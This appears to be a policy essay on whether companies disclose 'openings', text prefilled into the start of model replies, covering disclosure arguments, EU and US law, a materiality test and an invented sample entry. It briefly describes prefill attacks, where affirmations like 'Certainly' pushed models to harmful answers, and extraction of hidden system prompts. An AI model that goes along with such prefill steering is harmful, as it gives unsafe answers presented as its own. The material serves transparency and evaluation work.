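Models rarely point out an inserted opening, so most people will learn of one only if whoever inserted it tells them. A company can disclose that an opening exists, its exact text, or its measured effects. It can tell end users, business customers, outside evaluators, regulators or the model itself. What each needs to know differs. A programmer whose software fails on an unmatched think tag needs the exact text. A student using a homework app doesn't need the text but may want to know that the app's settings make it worse at algebra.

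Nearly all the published arguments about disclosure concern system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before a conversation. Applying them to openings is an inference, as is any argument below without a named author.

### Reasons to disclose

Readers take the words of a reply to be the model's own. In an example from Anthropic's old prefilling guide, a user asks for Claude's favourite colour. The API customer has written the start of the answer, which says that the assistant has no favourite but picks green anyway, and ends at "because". Claude supplies only the reason. Anyone who read the full sentence in a product would think Claude had chosen green.

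*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) makes the same argument about system prompts. Users may credit the model with behaviour that comes from an instruction they can't see, and so misjudge what the model can do. An opening makes this mistake easier because it is part of the reply, whereas a system prompt only influences the reply. The mistake is harmless if the opening is a greeting, but more serious if it expresses a judgement, such as a recommendation or "You're right".

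Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 users. 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts, although 73% accepted that publishing them carries security risks. Users disagreed about how much to disclose, with 27% asking for the full text and 23% for a summary. The general public may care less about transparency, because the researchers had first explained system prompts to the participants and shown them real examples, and 44% of the participants used AI at least daily.

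According to IDEEAS Lab's *The Hidden Impact of System Prompts in AI Interactions*, researchers who can't see the system prompt can't properly document their method, explain why two products differ or repeat a finding. The Olmo-3-7B results support this for openings, since one line break made the model less accurate and two made it more accurate. "A short neutral opening" could describe either, so an evaluator needs the exact string.

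AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* makes the political argument that anyone who wants to bias a model quickly will do it in the prompt, since that takes no training, and that publishing the prompt would expose them. An opening is just as quick to change and probably harder to discover. People extract hidden system prompts by prompting the model to repeat them, and the most popular collection of these prompts that Neumann and colleagues used had 65,900 stars on GitHub in July 2025. But nothing in the token sequence separates an opening from the rest of the reply, so a request to repeat the instructions gives the model no particular cue to include it.

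Rager and Bau extend the argument from prompts to the model itself. They praise DeepSeek for releasing R1 in a form outsiders could audit and say users of any AI product should be able to learn what goals its model pursues.

### Reasons for secrecy

Neumann and colleagues list the usual reasons for keeping system prompts confidential, including preventing attacks, stopping users from finding ways around safety rules and protecting proprietary methods. The AI Futures Project partly accepts the security concern. It proposes blacking out the dangerous passages, explaining why, and having independent experts confirm that nothing else is hidden in the blacked-out text.

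Most openings contain nothing that needs redacting. Any user can see that every reply starts with "Certainly," so an attacker learns nothing new when the company discloses it. If the API accepts prefills, the attacker can already write a better opening, and if it doesn't, knowing the company's opening doesn't let them change it. Secrecy is more useful for an opening meant to prompt a safety check, because an attacker who knows the opening could word requests to counter it. Detailed test results are also sensitive, so a company can publish the rate of harmful answers and share the requests that produced them only with evaluators and regulators.

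Evaluators also have to decide whether to disclose their audit methods. Rager and Bau point out that publishing a method lets developers train against it without fixing the underlying problem. They published theirs because prefilling was already well known, but they expect the decision to be harder for newer techniques.

The trade-secret argument for withholding an opening is stronger than its short length suggests. Finding the two tokens that nearly doubled Olmo-3-7B's MATH-500 score required a search method built for the purpose, and a competitor could easily copy them, though it would need the same model to benefit. A company could still disclose that the opening exists and what it does, and show the text to evaluators under a confidentiality agreement.

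The last objection is that users don't want notices about details as small as a curly brace. This is a good argument against showing every opening to every user, but it has little force against a page of technical documentation that only programmers will open. In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, participants who saw a case against transparency worried mainly about information overload and impracticality. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures Are Key to Customer Trust* quotes experts on AI disclosure in general who warn that poor disclosures can reduce transparency. One of them, Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute, wants disclosures written in plain English and not buried in the terms and conditions.

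Telling the model about a fixed opening may change its behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.5 was warned about prefills, it abandoned inserted text more often, but it also abandoned more text that nobody had altered. A deployer that tells the model about the opening could therefore cause the model to abandon it. An evaluator who gives such a warning should report it as part of the test conditions.

A reasonable division of the information looks like this:

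| Audience | That an opening exists | Exact text | Measured effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users | If it materially changes answers | On a linked page, unless sensitive | One plain sentence, if material |
| Business customers | Yes | Yes, in confidence if necessary | Yes |
| Evaluators | Yes | Yes, with token IDs | Yes, with the test method |
| Regulators | Yes | Yes, unredacted | Yes, with the requests that got through |
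| The model | Only if a test shows a benefit | It already receives the text | No |

### What companies publish

Developers who release open weights usually publish their openings as part of the chat template. Hugging Face worked out how QwQ and Qwen3 handle reasoning differently by reading their templates. Neither model has a default system prompt, so a rule that covered only system prompts would require no disclosure for either, even though both templates can insert the start of a reply.

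Templates show the exact text to people who can read code. They don't include its measured effects or show what another company's server runs.

Practice on system prompts is more mixed. VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts winning praise for transparency* reported that Anthropic promised to keep publishing its prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic has published them since August 2024 for its website and mobile apps, but not for its API, and that the published versions leave out tool descriptions. In November 2025 the institute found no published system prompts for the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. DeepSeek's weights are open, so whoever hosts the model chooses the prompt, but the institute had reported in July 2025 that DeepSeek's own service did not disclose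 its prompt.

xAI publishes the prompts for Grok in a public repository. Besides the prompts for its chat products, the repository contains "injected prefix prompts" for Grok models available through the API. This is the closest precedent for disclosing an opening, because xAI shows customers text that it adds to their requests. Judging by the name, though, the text comes before the conversation rather than at the start of the reply.

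### Disputes over inserted text

xAI began publishing after a scandal. In May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, and the company blamed an employee's unauthorised change. The AI Futures Project reproduces an instruction that Grok itself gave as the cause, while warning that Grok may have made it up. It also mentions a theory that the instruction entered through a peripheral tool and not through the system prompt. If so, publishing the system prompt would not have revealed it. The same would be true of text inserted into the reply.

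The published log proved useful two months later, when Grok produced antisemitic posts, because outsiders could date each change to the prompt. Neumann and colleagues trace xAI's edits through one week of July 2025. xAI removed a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims on July 9, added a milder version on July 12, and on July 15 told Grok to reason independently of anything Musk or the company had said.

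Even so, xAI's openness was incomplete. Willison reports that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its system prompt and said it had been instructed to refuse. An xAI engineer had earlier written that the company left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see them.

The dispute over Google's Gemini image generator is closer to the problem of attribution. In 2024, Gemini added racial diversity to pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers. The AI Futures Project attributes this to a hidden line that told the model to specify different genders and ethnicities "if I forgot to do so". The line is written in the user's voice, though the user didn't write it, and ends with an order not to reveal the guidelines. A fixed opening similarly presents words as the model's own when the model didn't generate them.

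All of these disputes concern system prompts or other instructions. The complaints about DeepSeek's change to the opening in R1's template were about broken software, and users could read the new text themselves.

### EU rules

In the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a chatbot on the market under its own name is a "provider", even if another company made the model. An organisation that uses the chatbot professionally is a "deployer".

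Article 50, the Act's best-known transparency rule, does not require companies to disclose fixed openings. A company can write the first sentence of every chatbot reply and still comply in full. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. Companies must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must put a machine-readable mark on generated content. Further duties cover emotion recognition, deepfakes and some published text. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date and €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover as the maximum fine.

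Article 53 comes closer. It covers the documentation that model developers give to businesses building on their models. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the format of inputs and outputs and the technical means, such as instructions for use, needed to integrate the model. An opening that the business has to supply, or that its software has to handle, arguably belongs in that documentation. The case is weaker for an opening that the developer's server adds invisibly, since the business can integrate the model without knowing about it.

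The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides a form for meeting this duty. The form recommends 100 words for describing the technical means of integration to businesses that build on the model. Those businesses can request more information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer normally has 14 days to answer, subject to protection for trade secrets. A customer who suspects that an opening is lowering accuracy could make such a request. Most open-source models are exempt, but their templates are already public.

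The code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, requires developers to give the EU's AI Office a report that includes "the system prompt". Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that this covers the prompts for all of the developer's own products, including its API, but probably not those written by its customers. Openings seem to fall outside the requirement because the code defines a system prompt as material that the model receives "before a user interaction begins", and an opening comes after the user's message.

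Another measure in the chapter fits better. It requires developers to give the AI Office, on request, a detailed description of how the model is integrated into AI systems and how the software components feed into each other. Chan suggests it as a fallback for obtaining system prompts, and a template that inserts text into the reply is plainly one of those components. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These would also show an opening if the developer logged everything the model received. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive material removed.

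The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary. The Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026. Chan notes that developers who don't sign the code must still explain how they comply, and that the code is the benchmark for their compliance.

The Act requires more for high-risk uses, such as some in hiring or education. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, Article 13 requires the company selling the system to give its professional users instructions that cover the expected accuracy and known circumstances that affect it. The company could hardly leave out a setting that skips reasoning and lowers accuracy by ten points. But this duty is not yet in force, because the July amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The Future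 of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of those amendments, shows no change to Article 13 or Article 53 themselves.

Article 5 also bans purposefully deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An opening could be part of such a technique, for example if it made an AI financial adviser recommend one company's product in every reply. An ordinary format opening is far from meeting these conditions.

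The clearest gap concerns companies that host someone else's open model and add an opening. Such a company is not obviously the developer of a new model, and it may not sell a finished product either, so its customers would do better to ask for disclosure in the contract.

### US rules

In the United States, general consumer law matters more than AI law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and states have similar laws. The commission has long considered a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices.

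Failing to disclose an opening curly brace would not meet that test. A company would be at more risk if it advertised a benchmark score measured with reasoning on, then sold a product whose template switches reasoning off. It would also be at more risk if it wrote a recommendation itself and presented it as the model's independent view. No court appears to have ruled on a hidden opening.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Like Article 50, it concerns whether the speaker is a machine, not who wrote the words. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI, as enacted, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, but not system prompts or openings.

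Federal purchasing rules come closest to addressing this subject. A July 2025 executive order on ideological bias in AI lets companies that sell language models to the government show transparency by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specification, evaluations or other documents. Those other documents could include a template, but the order does not mention one.

### When an opening is material

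The law leaves most of the choice to companies, so they need their own rule. A workable rule is to disclose an opening to end users if it measurably changes refusals, accuracy or expressed agreement. The company first sets the smallest change that would count, then uses the tests already described to compare replies to the same requests with and without the opening.

Suppose the limit for accuracy is 2 percentage points. The opening is material if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect on accuracy lies beyond that limit, and immaterial if the whole interval lies within it. Any other result means the test was too small to decide. The company should then treat the opening as material until it has run a larger test, because otherwise it could avoid disclosure by running a test that was too small.

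In the earlier example of a curly brace tested on 500 questions, the interval ran from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.0, which is too wide to show whether the brace is material. If the same proportions held over 2,000 questions, the interval would run from a loss of 1.7 to a gain of 0.1, and the brace would be immaterial.

The limit should be lower for harmful answers than for arithmetic mistakes. Improvements count toward it too, because an evaluator who doesn't know about a helpful opening can't reproduce the score.

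### Four openings put to the test

| Opening | Refusals | Accuracy | Expressed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curly brace | Not measured separately | Depends on whether the answer field comes first | Not measured |
| A forced reasoning tag | Not measured separately | DeepSeek added it to R1 because skipped reasoning could hurt performance | Not measured |
| An empty reasoning block | R1-70B refused 3 of 100 harmless requests | Qwen3 lost 9.5 to 11.6 points on MATH-500, and other models lost far more on harder problems | Not measured |
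| "Certainly" | Generic affirmations led to harmful answers on 19.6% of requests across six large models | A generic prefix changed one model's factual accuracy by less than a point | Not measured, but the word can itself be an answer |

The company should document the opening brace for business customers, whose software may have to join it to the rest of the reply. End users seldom see the JSON. If the test shows that putting the answer field first reduces accuracy, the company should reorder the fields, which is easier than writing a warning.

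Given DeepSeek's own explanation, the forced reasoning tag is material for the original R1, though the May 2025 version depends on it less. Hosts, customers and evaluators need the exact text, because omitting the tag can lower accuracy, and software that doesn't expect it can break. A notice to end users would add little, since the tag only makes the model work as its developer intended. A company that relies on this exception to the rule should be able to show that the published scores were obtained with the tag in place.

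The case for telling end users about an opening is clearest when it makes the model skip reasoning. Users see a short, confident answer and can't tell that the model produced it without reasoning. If the product lets them, they can also respond to the disclosure by switching reasoning back on.

"Certainly" deserves the most suspicion of the four, though it looks the most innocent. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, the company has answered yes before the model has written a word. No study cited here measured the effect of "Certainly", so the company would have to test it on its own model. If the word increases harmful answers or agreement with false claims, the company should remove it rather than just disclose it.

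### A sample entry

The following entry is for an imaginary homework app built on Qwen3-14B. The app has a Quick mode that skips reasoning and a Full mode that doesn't. All the test results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opening | Empty reasoning block: opening think tag, blank line, closing think tag, blank line (exact characters and token IDs attached) |
| Who inserts it, and when | The app's server, through the chat template, at the start of every Quick mode reply |
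| Purpose | Shorter waits and lower cost |
| Versions | Qwen3-14B, with the release date of the weights and the hash of the template |
| Accuracy | 86.5% in Quick mode, 94.0% in Full mode, on the same 800 homework questions. Difference: −7.5 points (95% interval −10.0 to −5.0) |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14 of 400 in Quick mode, 12 of 400 in Full mode |
| Harmful answers | 3 of 300 in Quick mode, 2 of 300 in Full mode; too few to rule out a small change |
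| Agreement with false claims | Not tested |
| How to avoid it | Select Full mode |
| Last tested | November 2026; repeat after any change to the model or template |

This version is for business customers and evaluators. The entry marks one of the three effects as untested, which is more useful to them than a blank space. It also gives the template version, so they can tell when the results are out of date.

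Students need only a sentence or two beside the mode switch: "Quick mode skips the working. In our tests, it got more than twice as many homework questions wrong as Full mode." In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, respondents most often wanted such information at first use (60%), after an update (55%) and in the settings (55%). The app could show the notice the first time a student selects Quick mode, keep it in the settings, and show it again if a new test changes the figures.
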